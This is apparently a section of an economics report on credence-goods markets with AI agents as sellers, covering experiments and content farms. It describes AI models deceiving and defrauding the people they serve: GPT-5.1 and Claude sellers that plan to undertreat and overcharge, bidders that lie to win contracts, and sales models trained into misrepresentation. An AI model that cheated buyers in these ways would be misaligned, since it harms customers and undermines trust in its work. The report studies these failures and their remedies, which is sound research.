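If this explanation is right, the result is a poor guide to agents that care only about income. Such agents would not overtreat buyers out of envy, so equal margins might work better on them than on the students. But they would also lack the scruples of the 27% of sellers who supplied adequate treatment in all 16 rounds when no rule applied and each buyer faced one seller.

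Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect. With one seller per buyer and no rule, recognition reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% of cases but did not reduce undertreatment. Buyers could remember only their own experience, and a buyer with a small problem is satisfied with the small treatment whether or not the seller is honest.

Field experiments have found similar behaviour in real markets. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 28%, recommended treatment. Dentists recommended it less often when the patient appeared to have higher socioeconomic status. Those with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose needless work, which fits Darby and Karni's argument about idle capacity. The 28% may include honest mistakes and excessive caution as well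 as fraud.

Taxi rides offer clearer evidence, because researchers can measure both the detour and the correct fare. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) had three men with hidden GPS loggers take 174 rides in Athens, leaving the same stand for the same destination a minute or two apart. One named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said so in English. Drivers took detours that were on average twice as long with the two who said they did not know the city. They overcharged the English speaker, who probably seemed unfamiliar with the fare rules, on 19% of rides, compared with 7% for the Greek speakers. Each kind of fraud therefore increased when the passenger lacked the information to detect it. The published version, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), confirmed both patterns but dropped an earlier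 finding that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more.

Sellers also cheat more when someone other than the customer pays. *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (Riley, 2017) describes a second Athens experiment, of 400 rides, in which some passengers mentioned that their employer would cover the fare. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter) calls the drivers' response second-degree moral hazard, because the driver expects the passenger not to care about the cost. Drivers overcharged on 37% of these rides and on 20% of the others. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe an experiment with Austrian computer repair shops, where the average bill was about €70 but rose by more than 80% if the shop knew that insurance would pay. The shops mainly fitted unnecessary parts and billed for extra working time.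 Sellers may likewise expect a software agent that buys services with its owner's money not to care about the cost.

*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports that customers who researched their computer's fault and told the repairer their uncertain diagnosis paid more on average. Online ratings, however, helped customers find good repairers at reasonable prices, especially on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. Ratings may therefore discipline sellers better than the laboratory buyers' private memories did.

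### Services an agent might sell

None of these experiments involved security audits, legal memos, research summaries or code, but the theory suggests which fraud each would invite.

A security audit is a search for weaknesses that an attacker could use. An agent that runs one automated scanner and an agent that examines the system for days can both report that they found nothing serious. Undertreatment is therefore the main risk, and the client may discover it only after a break-in. If the agent also sells repairs, it has a reason to overtreat by describing harmless flaws as urgent.

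An agent writing a legal memo may do too much or too little work, depending on how the client pays. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review laboratory experiments in which doctors and medical students tended to overtreat patients when they earned a fee for each service, and to undertreat them when they received a fixed fee per patient. A client who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable may not know whether the answer takes a paragraph or twenty pages, so a fee by the hour or page encourages the agent to do more than the client needs. A fixed fee encourages it to skip the search for recent cases, and the client may not notice unless the contract ends in a dispute. The client can easily check that the cited cases exist, but this won't show whether the memo left out the most important one.

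Agents can overcharge most easily for research summaries. The buyer sees the summary but not the reading behind it, so an agent could charge for reviewing sixty papers after reading ten abstracts. This would be harder if someone other than the agent logged which documents it opened. Even then, the buyer could not tell from the log whether the agent had understood the papers or reported them fairly.

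A buyer of code can detect undertreatment with tests that cover what the program must do, but is less likely to know how much work the job needed. An agent that charges by the hour, or by the amount of computing it uses, could overtreat by rebuilding an entire system when changing one setting would have solved the problem, and the new system would pass every test.

### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

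Tests protect a buyer only against the faults they are designed to detect. Suppose half of the programs buyers order will be exposed to attackers and need secure code, which costs the agent 6. The other half will run where no attacker can reach them, so ordinary code costing 2 is enough. The tests check only whether the program does its job, so ordinary code passes in both cases. A buyer who needed secure code but received ordinary code may not notice for years, because the program works.

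Insecure code differs from the standard credence good, where undertreatment fails at once. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two traditions in the study of credence goods. In the one their experiment follows, buyers can see whether the product worked but do not know what they needed, as with a repair. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food. Insecure code fits the second tradition until someone attacks it, when the buyer can see that it failed.

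The delay removes one of the few checks on sellers in the experiment, which was that buyers traded less after being undertreated. Buyers without liability protection had a 57% chance of trading in the next round after adequate treatment and a 32% chance after undertreatment. Buyers of insecure code would keep returning because they would have had no bad experience to learn from. A buyer who took a passed test as proof of a complete solution would pay up to 8 for code that cost the agent 2. Competition might lower that price, but it would not make the code more secure.

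Delay also weakens liability, the rule that worked best in the laboratory. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a poor repair may hold for some time, so the seller's liability must last longer. But a longer liability period makes it more likely that the product will fail for another reason during that period, and a fully protected customer has less reason to take care of the product. With code, an attacker might get in through the client's weak password or a flaw in another company's software, and the agent could blame either.

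Writing ordinary code when the buyer needs secure code saves the agent 4. Let r be the probability that the flaw comes to light and the buyer can trace it to the agent, and let D be the damages the agent would then pay. Since the agent already has its payment, the honesty condition becomes:

r × D ≥ 4

If the damages equal the full value of the solution, 10, the probability must be at least 0.4. If the probability is only 0.05, the damages must be at least 80, or 16 times the price of 5 that buyers pay under liability. An agent with little money could not pay that much.

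Verifiability does not have this problem because it depends on what the agent delivered, not on how the program later performs. If buyers could tell secure code from ordinary code at delivery, prices of 3 and 7 would remove the agent's reason to supply the wrong kind, even if no attack ever came. A buyer who already knew that the program would face attackers could order secure code and check that the agent delivered it.

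Receiving the source code is not enough to let most buyers verify a program's quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly note that replaced car parts do not help a customer who cannot tell an oil filter from an air filter. Most buyers would need a reliable scanning tool or an independent reviewer. In the standard market, verifiability raises the buyer's expected gain from 2 to 5, so a buyer would pay at most 3 per program for the check. The buyer would skip a more expensive check even if a break-in would also expose the personal data of all the program's users.

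## How language models behave as sellers of such services

The students who played sellers in the credence goods experiment cheated often, though less than pure self-interest predicts. Researchers have since given language models the role of seller. A model may sell bad work because it chooses to cheat when it can, or it may do so without intending to cheat, because competition removes the agents whose work costs more to produce. Experiments on what models choose may not show what a market would select, and vice versa.

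### GPT-5.1 as seller and buyer

Erlei and Meub used copies of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, as all eight participants in the standard market. Each seller posted one price for the small treatment and one for the large, and buyers saw only these prices. Before knowing which buyers would choose it, each seller also decided how it would treat each of the four buyers and what it would charge them, so the researchers could measure planned fraud even when nobody traded.

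Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two players' total payoff. They tested each of these four versions with no rule, with verifiability and with liability, running 50 separate one-round markets in each of the 12 conditions.

Without a rule, both self-interested sellers and sellers with no objective always planned to supply the small treatment and bill for the large one. Sellers that pursued fairness or total payoff planned almost no fraud, apart from some overtreatment by those pursuing fairness.

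Most of these markets collapsed. A buyer who expects undertreatment should pay no more than 3, but three of the four groups of sellers charged an average of 7 or 8 for the large treatment, and no buyer approached them. The fair sellers would mostly have been honest, but buyers could not know this. Only the total-payoff sellers, with average prices of 2 and 6, found customers, and nearly every buyer traded with them. These buyers were lucky that their sellers were honest, because a dishonest seller charging 6 would have left them with an average loss of 1.

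Under the verifiability rule, buyers again looked at how high the prices were and paid little attention to the margins. Sellers with no objective charged an average of 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the large, for profits of 2 and 1. A buyer who worked this out would expect undertreatment and an average gain of 1, and would decline to trade and take the sure 1.6, but every buyer traded. The self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9, for a profit of 3 either way. Honest treatment at those prices would have been worth 3 to a buyer, but no buyers traded with them.

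Avoiding the self-interested sellers was the right decision, because they planned to undertreat even though it earned them nothing extra. This is a problem for equal-margin pricing, which relies on sellers being honest when they gain nothing by cheating. GPT-5.1 may have compared the treatments' costs instead of their profits.

Liability brought every buyer into the market but did not keep prices down. Self-interested sellers and those with no objective charged 8 for either treatment, when competition should have pushed the price to 5. The buyer kept 2 and the seller made 4 on average.

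### Sixteen rounds of trade

Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition. They left out liability because it had already solved undertreatment. Prices fell quickly. With self-interested sellers and no rule, almost no buyer traded at first, but nearly all did from the fourth round on. Sellers continued to commit fraud at the lower prices.

The table compares these markets with the student experiment in cases where buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Human sellers received 1.6 in any round without a customer, while the models received nothing, so the table excludes that payment from human incomes.

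| Sellers | Large problems undertreated, no rule | Large problems undertreated, verifiability | Average price paid, no rule | Average price paid, verifiability | Seller's income per round, no rule | Seller's income per round, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% | 5.35 | 5.19 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 100% | 4.66 | 2.70 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 97% | 3.95 | 2.67 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
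| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 0% | 4.37 | 5.80 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3.43 | 4.27 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

The models cheated almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in their instructions, while the students varied considerably from one to another. The model buyers also tended to choose the cheapest seller. In a typical round, a seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two among the students.

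Sellers behaved little better when buyers could recognise them. Sellers with no objective undertreated 87% of large problems, down from nearly all, and self-interested sellers still undertreated every one. With no rule, buyers facing recognisable self-interested sellers earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by never trading.

Erlei and Meub report that, with self-interested sellers without a rule, the group of eight earned a total of 15.2 a round when buyers could not recognise sellers and only 9.8 when they could. With sellers that had no objective, recognition instead raised total income from 14.6 to 20.2. Verifiability, which had helped the students, lowered it from 14.6 to 8.0. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation and verifiability have unpredictable effects on markets of AI agents.

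Much of this may be chance. When a seller supplies the small treatment, the buyer and seller together gain 8 if the problem was small and lose 2 if it was large, an average gain of 3 when both are equally likely. Four such trades produce 12 a round. The self-interested sellers undertreated every large problem, so 15.2 is more than their market should have averaged. The reported prices, trades and incomes fit together only if about 69% of the buyers who traded in that market had small problems, compared with about 47% in the market where buyers could recognise sellers. Had the shares been equal, both markets would have produced between 10 and 11. The same calculation for sellers with no objective gives shares of small problems from about 40% to 73%. The fraud rates and prices don't depend on this luck in the same way, so they are better evidence than the incomes.

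A market in which everyone trades and every seller cheats can still produce as much as one with some honest people. Such a market would yield 12 a round. Excluding payments to idle sellers, the student groups produced about 10.9 with no rule and 13.6 with verifiability. The students treated more problems properly but also stayed out of the market more often. Markets with fair or total-payoff sellers produced between 19.6 and 23.5, close to the maximum average of 24.

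These results may not show what GPT-5.1 would do in a real business. Erlei and Meub asked it to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, and reminded it that it had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. Sellers with no stated objective also received this reminder, which a model could take as a hint to undertreat. The neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B" may also have made undertreatment look like a permitted move in a game, and a model that undertreats Player B might not undertreat a patient. Later models also differ widely in how often they cheat, so the results for one model are a weak guide to the next.

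### Human buyers, and owners who choose the objective

An earlier experiment partly addresses the concern about pretend stakes. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied one-round markets made up of models, people or both, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. When Claude played every role, all buyers traded when there was liability, but none did without it, whatever the sellers' objective.

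People did much better. About two-thirds of human buyers approached a human seller even without a rule. Only 15% to 20% of sellers planned to overcharge, and roughly 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer in some way.

Erlei then had people buy from Claude. He told the model that it was playing for a real person, that its choices would affect real people's pay, and that its only aim was its owner's income. It still gave everyone the small treatment unless liability prevented this. With no rule, 44% to 50% of buyers approached Claude, compared with 66% for human sellers. The market produced about 38% of its possible income, compared with 61% with human sellers. Yet without liability, Claude earned more for its owners than human sellers earned for themselves, so sellers had a reason to use it even though it reduced the market's total income.

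One version of Claude also received the records of 300 human buyers' choices. Under verifiability, it charged 4 and 8 for the two treatments, while Claude without the records charged 4 and 7. The higher second price gave it the same profit on both treatments, and about two-thirds of buyers approached it, as many as approached human sellers. Buyers had some reason to trust these prices, because people who set equal margins are often honest, but Claude undertreated every large problem. An agent that learns from sales records could easily learn to use other signs of good faith dishonestly, such as by offering a guarantee it can't honour.

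In the last part of the experiment, human sellers could let Claude make their pricing and treatment decisions. A large majority did, and even more did when they could also choose Claude's objective. The most popular objectives were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff, while a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness. A small majority picked an objective that gave the buyer's payoff some weight.

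Whether buyers could see the objective made a great difference. In markets without a rule:

- The share of buyers who traded rose from 66% to 80% when Erlei showed them the objectives.
- Self-interested versions of Claude went from attracting 53% of buyers to 11%, and total-payoff versions from 20% to 58%.
- The market achieved 74% of its possible income, up from 52%.

This was a large improvement from a single line of disclosure, though liability did somewhat better. Sellers earned the most, an average of 1.9 each, when every delegated Claude was self-interested and buyers did not know it. They averaged 1.5 under disclosure, so they would have reason to resist or evade a disclosure rule.

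Erlei guaranteed that the displayed objective was the real one, which an ordinary marketplace could not easily do. His sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice. Sellers who knew would have a commercial reason to pick a generous objective, which might be just as good for buyers, but also a reason to display one objective and use another. Even a seller that uses the objective it displays may overcharge. Under liability, Claude with the total-payoff objective overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller and leaves the total unchanged.

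### Winning customers who never see the work

Sellers in the standard market compete only on price. Someone selling a website or a security audit also describes the product and their own abilities, and can lie about both. Two experiments pressured models to win customers but did not instruct them to deceive anyone.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had two models bid for a contract in each of 50 invented business scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder can meet both terms. The junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the senior one can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder knew its own limits and had the task of persuading the client. Another model, GPT-4o, played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. It also served as the auditor, comparing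 the statements with the facts.

After a session, the bidder could reflect on why it had won or lost and rewrite its strategy. Before any revision, the six models made at least one false claim in between 84% and 94% of sessions, even though the instructions had not given permission to deceive. After revision, the range was between 90% and 98%. The high starting rates left little room for a rise, but Ying and colleagues present the one they found as evidence that competition drives agents towards deception.

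The bidders' win rates changed far more. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 6% to 48%. These figures are hard to interpret because the two bidders' initial win rates add up to at most 12%, even though the client was told to name one of them as the winner.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues advised some bidders to win honestly and warned them that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won all its bids after this advice, but the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of the turns. Deceptive strategies carried over better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won all its bids after advice to deceive and 67% after advice to be honest.

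The scenarios largely explain these results. In the online shop example, an honest bidder has to admit that it can't meet the client's terms. The scenario ends when the client chooses a bidder, so nobody finds out on day 14 that the shop isn't ready. Both the chance of detection and the penalty in the honesty condition are therefore zero, and any gain from lying makes it worthwhile. Bidders might behave differently if they had to deliver the work, return the money or bid again under the same name. The experiment shows that several 2025 models will lie to win a contract in such a setting, but not that lying would remain the better strategy in a lasting market.

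GPT-4o's judgments seem to be less of a problem. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and mostly agreed on which turns were deceptive.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from real Amazon descriptions of electronics. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different biographies, who picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

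Their headline result for sales is a 6.3% increase alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The increase is in how often simulated customers chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original's. They did so 56.3% of the time, or 6.3 points more often than chance. The two figures come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches alone produced the 6.3-point gain, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The method that added customers' comments produced the 14.0% rise, with a gain of 5.9 points.

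Misrepresentation was also rare before and after training. The 14.0% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches across the 1,024 test products. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o judge three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share of pitches, 2.54%, before and after training. This evidence alone does not clearly show that misrepresentation increased.

Results from a second set of simulated customers, who had a demographic profile, such as age and income, instead of a biography, also support the claim. Training Llama on their choices and comments raised the share of pitches containing misrepresentation from 2.4% to 3.6%, and the share rose in every run. In one example of misrepresentation from the main experiment, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

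The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product, so they couldn't discover that a claim was false and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users with outside knowledge might punish invented claims. Their experiment also gives some reason to doubt that deception sold the products. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with almost no gain in sales, and in a social media version of the task, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

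El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Training towards approval can thus weaken the effect of such an instruction even if no one rewards lying directly, because the winning pitches contain a few more false claims than the losing ones. A developer who trained a sales agent on completed purchases could make it less truthful without noticing, especially if the number of pitches with false claims rose from two in a hundred to three.

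### Selection without a plan to cheat

The models in these experiments could see a customer to win over or a payoff to raise, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents never learned how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Each market had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote.

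When an agent ran out of money, it left the market. Claude then wrote instructions for its replacement by modifying the instructions of one of the five most profitable surviving agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times.

Both markets began with 37% of answers correct. Accuracy rose to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell to 10% in the one that charged for tokens, where the average answer also shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Agents in the first market ended up with instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the second with "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Claude had to work through the multiplication in writing to get it right, so selection for short answers lowered accuracy.

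The pressure was so strong because the average agent initially lost money in both markets. At the starting accuracy, an average agent facing fines lost 215 units a round and needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. An average agent paying for tokens lost 209 units a round and had to keep its answers under 100 tokens to avoid a loss. Even at the end, the average answer in that market was too long to be profitable, so the agents with wordier instructions were still going bankrupt.

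In a comparison market, two randomly chosen agents left each round regardless of their results, which helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting prompts. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to add careful instructions when it rewrites a prompt. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may have come from this tendency. The collapse in the market with token charges happened despite it.

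The payer in the token market paid for submitted answers as a proxy for correct ones, and nine out of ten were wrong. The agents were following an instruction to be quick, and none had decided to cheat. Tests of whether a model is willing to deceive could therefore miss this kind of failure.

This result depends on good work costing more than bad work. Pilgrim and colleagues turned off Claude's extended reasoning and gave it no calculator. With a calculator, an agent could answer briefly and correctly, and the charge for tokens would no longer reduce accuracy. The experiment also didn't let agents look for other work or let buyers leave after a run of wrong answers. Agents in a real market would face both pressures, and buyers of arithmetic would notice errors quickly.

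### Which sellers would stay in business

The incomes in the GPT-5.1 markets suggest that which sellers of credence goods survive would depend on the market's rules. With no rule, self-interested sellers made a profit. Fair sellers earned nothing on average and total-payoff sellers lost money, so neither could have paid for their own computing. Under verifiability, fair sellers earned more than self-interested ones.

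Those comparisons are between separate markets, since all four sellers in a market had the same objective. If honest and dishonest sellers competed directly and buyers could not tell them apart, the dishonest ones would have a cost advantage. At a flat price of 3, a seller that gives everyone the small treatment makes a profit of 1 per customer, while one that treats everyone properly loses an average of 1 per customer. Buyers who choose the lowest price, as GPT-5.1's buyers tended to, would drive honest sellers out faster.

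Liability removes this advantage because every seller must pay for a treatment that works. The fine in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market had a similar effect, helped by a checker that caught every error at no cost. Letting customers see the sellers' objectives also helped honest sellers in Erlei's experiment, where the self-interested versions of Claude lost most of their customers.

The owner's instructions also matter. GPT-5.1 undertreated nearly every large problem, but almost none when its objective was fairness. Many of the human sellers in Erlei's study chose to give weight to the buyer's payoff, but their livelihoods did not depend on the result. An owner who needs an agent to cover its own costs may choose differently.

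## Content farms: being paid for attention rather than usefulness

Someone selling a security audit has to convince the person who will use it that it is worth buying. A website funded by advertising is paid by advertisers rather than its readers, and it earns money when an ad appears on a reader's screen, whether or not the page helped. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap material to collect advertising or platform revenue, depend on this kind of payment.

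A content farm predicts what people will search for or watch and estimates how much ads beside that content would earn. It then produces the content for less and collects a small sum for each view.

### Software that chose the topics

Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006, used software to estimate how much revenue each piece would bring in before anyone produced it (Poynter, 2009). One algorithm collected popular search phrases, and the company checked how much advertisers would pay to appear beside them. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* gives "butterfly cake" and "shin splints" as examples of these phrases. A second algorithm looked for what people wanted to know about each phrase, so "shin splints" might become "equine treatment shin splints". It also took into account how much advertising revenue similar titles had earned.

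Freelancers then wrote the article or filmed the video, usually for $10 to $15. By late 2009 the company was producing about 4,000 pieces a day. Several companies worked this way at the time, and MediaShift (2010) found that they all assumed online content makes money only on a massive scale.

Demand Media's software chose tasks by expected income, as a profit-seeking agent would, although people had picked the business and still did the writing. The company lost money for its first few years. According to figures from its prospectus (Low, 2011), it lost $22.4 million on revenue of $198.4 million in 2009, and a further $6.3 million in the first nine months of 2010. It earned about $1.60 per user, whereas web publishers tended to need about $10 to be reliably profitable. Most visitors left almost as soon as they arrived, so they saw few ads.

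In February 2011, a month after Demand Media went public, Google changed its search rankings to push down sites full of shallow or copied articles. The change became known as Panda. The first version did little harm to Demand Media's main site, eHow, but the site lost search traffic when Google extended the change in April. The company later commissioned fewer articles and deleted many old ones. Panda reduced the number of views a shallow article could expect without changing what advertisers paid per view, so fewer topics were worth the writer's fee.

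### What one page earns

A page makes a profit if

v × a × m > c

where v is the number of views over the page's life, a is the number of ads in each view, m is what the publisher receives per ad, and c is the cost of producing the page.

Figures from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a trade body of large American advertisers, give a rough value for m. Advertisers in its survey paid an average of $4.42 per thousand ads in the first quarter of 2026 (ANA, 2026), and about 47% of such spending reached publishers in the third quarter of 2025 (ANA, 2025). Together, these figures give the publisher about $2.08 per thousand ads, so a page with five ads would earn roughly one cent per view. A cheap website would probably earn less, since the average includes ads on internet television.

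If each view earns one cent, an article needs 1,500 views to cover a writer's $15 fee, but only one view if it was generated for a cent.

A publisher can also show more ads during each visit. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* describes a page that showed one visitor 67 ads for the broker Schwab in less than ten minutes. At $2.08 per thousand, those ads would have earned the publisher 14 cents, though Schwab reached only one person.

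Luis Benavides's blogging agent, which Qu and colleagues cite, earned about ten cents a post. If it ran all week at a dollar an hour, each of its 2,000 posts cost 8.4 cents. A program that called a language model only when it needed text might spend much less. Search engines and platforms can reduce the income by showing the posts to fewer people, and the effect of such a demotion depends on the cost of production:

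| Cost per post | Profit per post before demotion | Loss of views that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 cents | 1.6 cents | 16% |
| 5 cents | 5 cents | 50% |
| 1 cent | 9 cents | 90% |
| 0.1 cents | 9.9 cents | 99% |

A demotion that halves traffic would ruin the first farm but still leave the third with a profit of four cents a post. Panda worked against articles that cost $15, and a similar change would have less effect on articles that cost a cent.

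Deleting the whole site or account is more effective, because the farm also loses its setup costs. If a site costs $50 to set up and then clears $5 a day, it must stay up ten days to break even. A platform can make such sites unprofitable by finding them sooner or by making new accounts more expensive to open.

Competition may do more damage than either. When posts become cheaper for everyone to produce, more farms enter, but readers have no more time to read. Revenue per post should then fall towards the cost of producing it, and the next agent to try blogging may not get ten cents. Benavides's agent also may not have chosen this work. Qu and colleagues report that it wrote and published the posts, but they don't report that it compared blogging with other businesses.

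### More sites, less advertising money

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the data, keeps the best-known count of AI content farms. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) listed 3,006 in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. To be included, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material with little human oversight, look like the work of human journalists, and not clearly disclose its use of AI. Many of these sites depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places ads on huge numbers of sites without regard to their quality.

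The Decoder reports that the count doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but doubling to 3,000 in a year requires an average of only 125 new sites a month. Either growth has recently accelerated, or NewsGuard has become better at finding sites. The second is plausible, because NewsGuard (2026) launched an automatic detector in March with Pangram Labs, which makes AI-text detection software.

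The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 such sites in French alone (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). NewsGuard's stricter criteria probably explain much of the difference. Some of Manach's sites translate articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others paraphrase the work of real journalists. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, an average of at least 25 each.

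Some operators buy a site that already has readers. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, report that Brown Brothers Media turned struggling news sites into AI content mills. The company halted publication in September 2026, at least temporarily, after their magazine, Futurism, investigated it.

The number of farms has grown, but large advertisers have moved most of their money away from such sites. ANA (2023) examined $123 million of programmatic spending by 21 companies. Made-for-advertising sites, which carry low-quality material and as many ads as possible, received 21% of the ads and 15% of the money. Those figures imply a price of about $2.50 per thousand ads on these sites and $3.70 elsewhere. ANA complained that buyers "chase cheap CPMs" (low prices per thousand ads). The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, though a few hundred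 could have reached most of the intended audience.

The share of ad spending that went to made-for-advertising sites fell to 4% in ANA's first follow-up, which covered 11 brands. ANA partly credited press attention, according to AdExchanger. The share reached a low of 0.39% in the third quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when ANA identified AI slop (careless, mass-produced AI material) as an emerging type. The number of participating advertisers also rose that quarter, from 54 to 86, so newcomers who had been buying less carefully may account for some of the increase in the share.

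The two trends are compatible. Opening another site costs almost nothing, and NewsGuard counts farms however little they earn. ANA's participants are large companies that volunteered to have their purchases examined, and smaller advertisers may still be buying ads on farms.

Still, the fall from 15% to about 1% is good evidence that advertisers can avoid poor sites once they look. Many did so without having to read the articles, by buying through private marketplaces, where selected publishers sell to invited buyers. These marketplaces accounted for 82% of spending in the third quarter of 2025. Advertisers also had a financial reason to avoid poor sites. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) compares advertisers by the share of their spending that went to ads people could see on acceptable sites. In the second quarter of 2026, the group with the lower share paid less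 per thousand ads ($6.55, against $7.90) but more per thousand ads that met the standard ($13.80, against $11.94). ANA (2026) describes case studies in which advertisers who bought on such adjusted prices cut their cost per sale, or other desired result, by nearly 40%.

A new site run by an agent would have trouble getting into a private marketplace, even if its articles were good.

### Video and the platforms' response

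Video farms earn a share of the platform's advertising revenue. The software company Kapwing looked at the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country in October 2025. Daily Dot reports that 278 of these 15,000 channels (less than 2%) published AI slop, and that those 278 had 63 billion views and estimated revenue of $117 million a year. New users may see much more of it, since Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* found that 104 of the first 500 short videos shown to a new account were AI-generated.

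The most viewed of these channels, Bandar Apna Dost in India, shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Its roughly 500 videos had 2.07 billion views, and Kapwing estimated its income at $4.25 million a year. Kapwing multiplied views by an average rate, so YouTube may have paid the channel much less. Kapwing also chose channels that were already popular, so their income is a poor guide to what a new channel would earn.

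YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised in January 2026 to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos. That month Net Influencer reported that 16 large channels had disappeared. Together they had been earning an estimated $9.8 million a year, about 8% of the revenue Kapwing had estimated for all 278 channels. Tubefilter (2026) counted at least 18 deleted or hidden channels but found that the genre was still prevalent.

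Google researchers have described a much larger operation. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' system closed 130,000 channels in six months on an unnamed major video platform. Another version of the paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues under the same title, explains the method in more detail but leaves out that number and refers to test data instead.

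The system first uses technical traces and upload times to find groups of accounts that probably share an operator or a script. A language model then briefly summarizes what a channel's videos show and how fast it publishes. A second model uses this summary to judge whether the channel is mass-producing synthetic material. The system acts on clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Automatic decisions to remove a channel are right 92% to 95% of the time. They catch 83% of channels with synthetic narrated stories but only 68% of those with AI-generated sexual material.

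This partly answers the worry that AI lowers the cost of production faster than the cost of checking. A farm saves money by using one template on many channels, but the repetition lets a platform judge the channels together, which costs less per video. The operator could also lose all the channels at once. An agent could avoid this by making each channel different, at some extra cost.

Grouping accounts also puts honest publishers at risk. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* relays newsletter writer Jim Louderback's warning that legitimate media companies also share templates and upload schedules. The Google researchers report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, but that figure doesn't include creators who never appealed or who lost their appeals.

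### Search, music and books

The number of closed channels does not show whether output fell, because their operators can open new ones. In music, uploads have clearly risen. The streaming service Deezer detects up to 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to *Dream machine* (2026), compared with about 10,000 in January 2025. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, but this evidently has not discouraged uploaders. That may be because a track costs so little to make, or because some uploaders use fake listeners to collect royalties.

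Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. Someone with 10,000 tracks that each get 500 streams a year therefore earns nothing from five million streams. This removes the income from spreading a small audience over a huge catalogue, which is how the 2,000-post agent made its money. Honest musicians with few listeners also lose a little income.

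In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day and began asking them to declare AI-generated text. The limit still allows one account to publish more than 1,000 books a year. Amazon did not show the declarations to readers, so outsiders could not use them to count AI-generated books or tell whether the limit had reduced their number.

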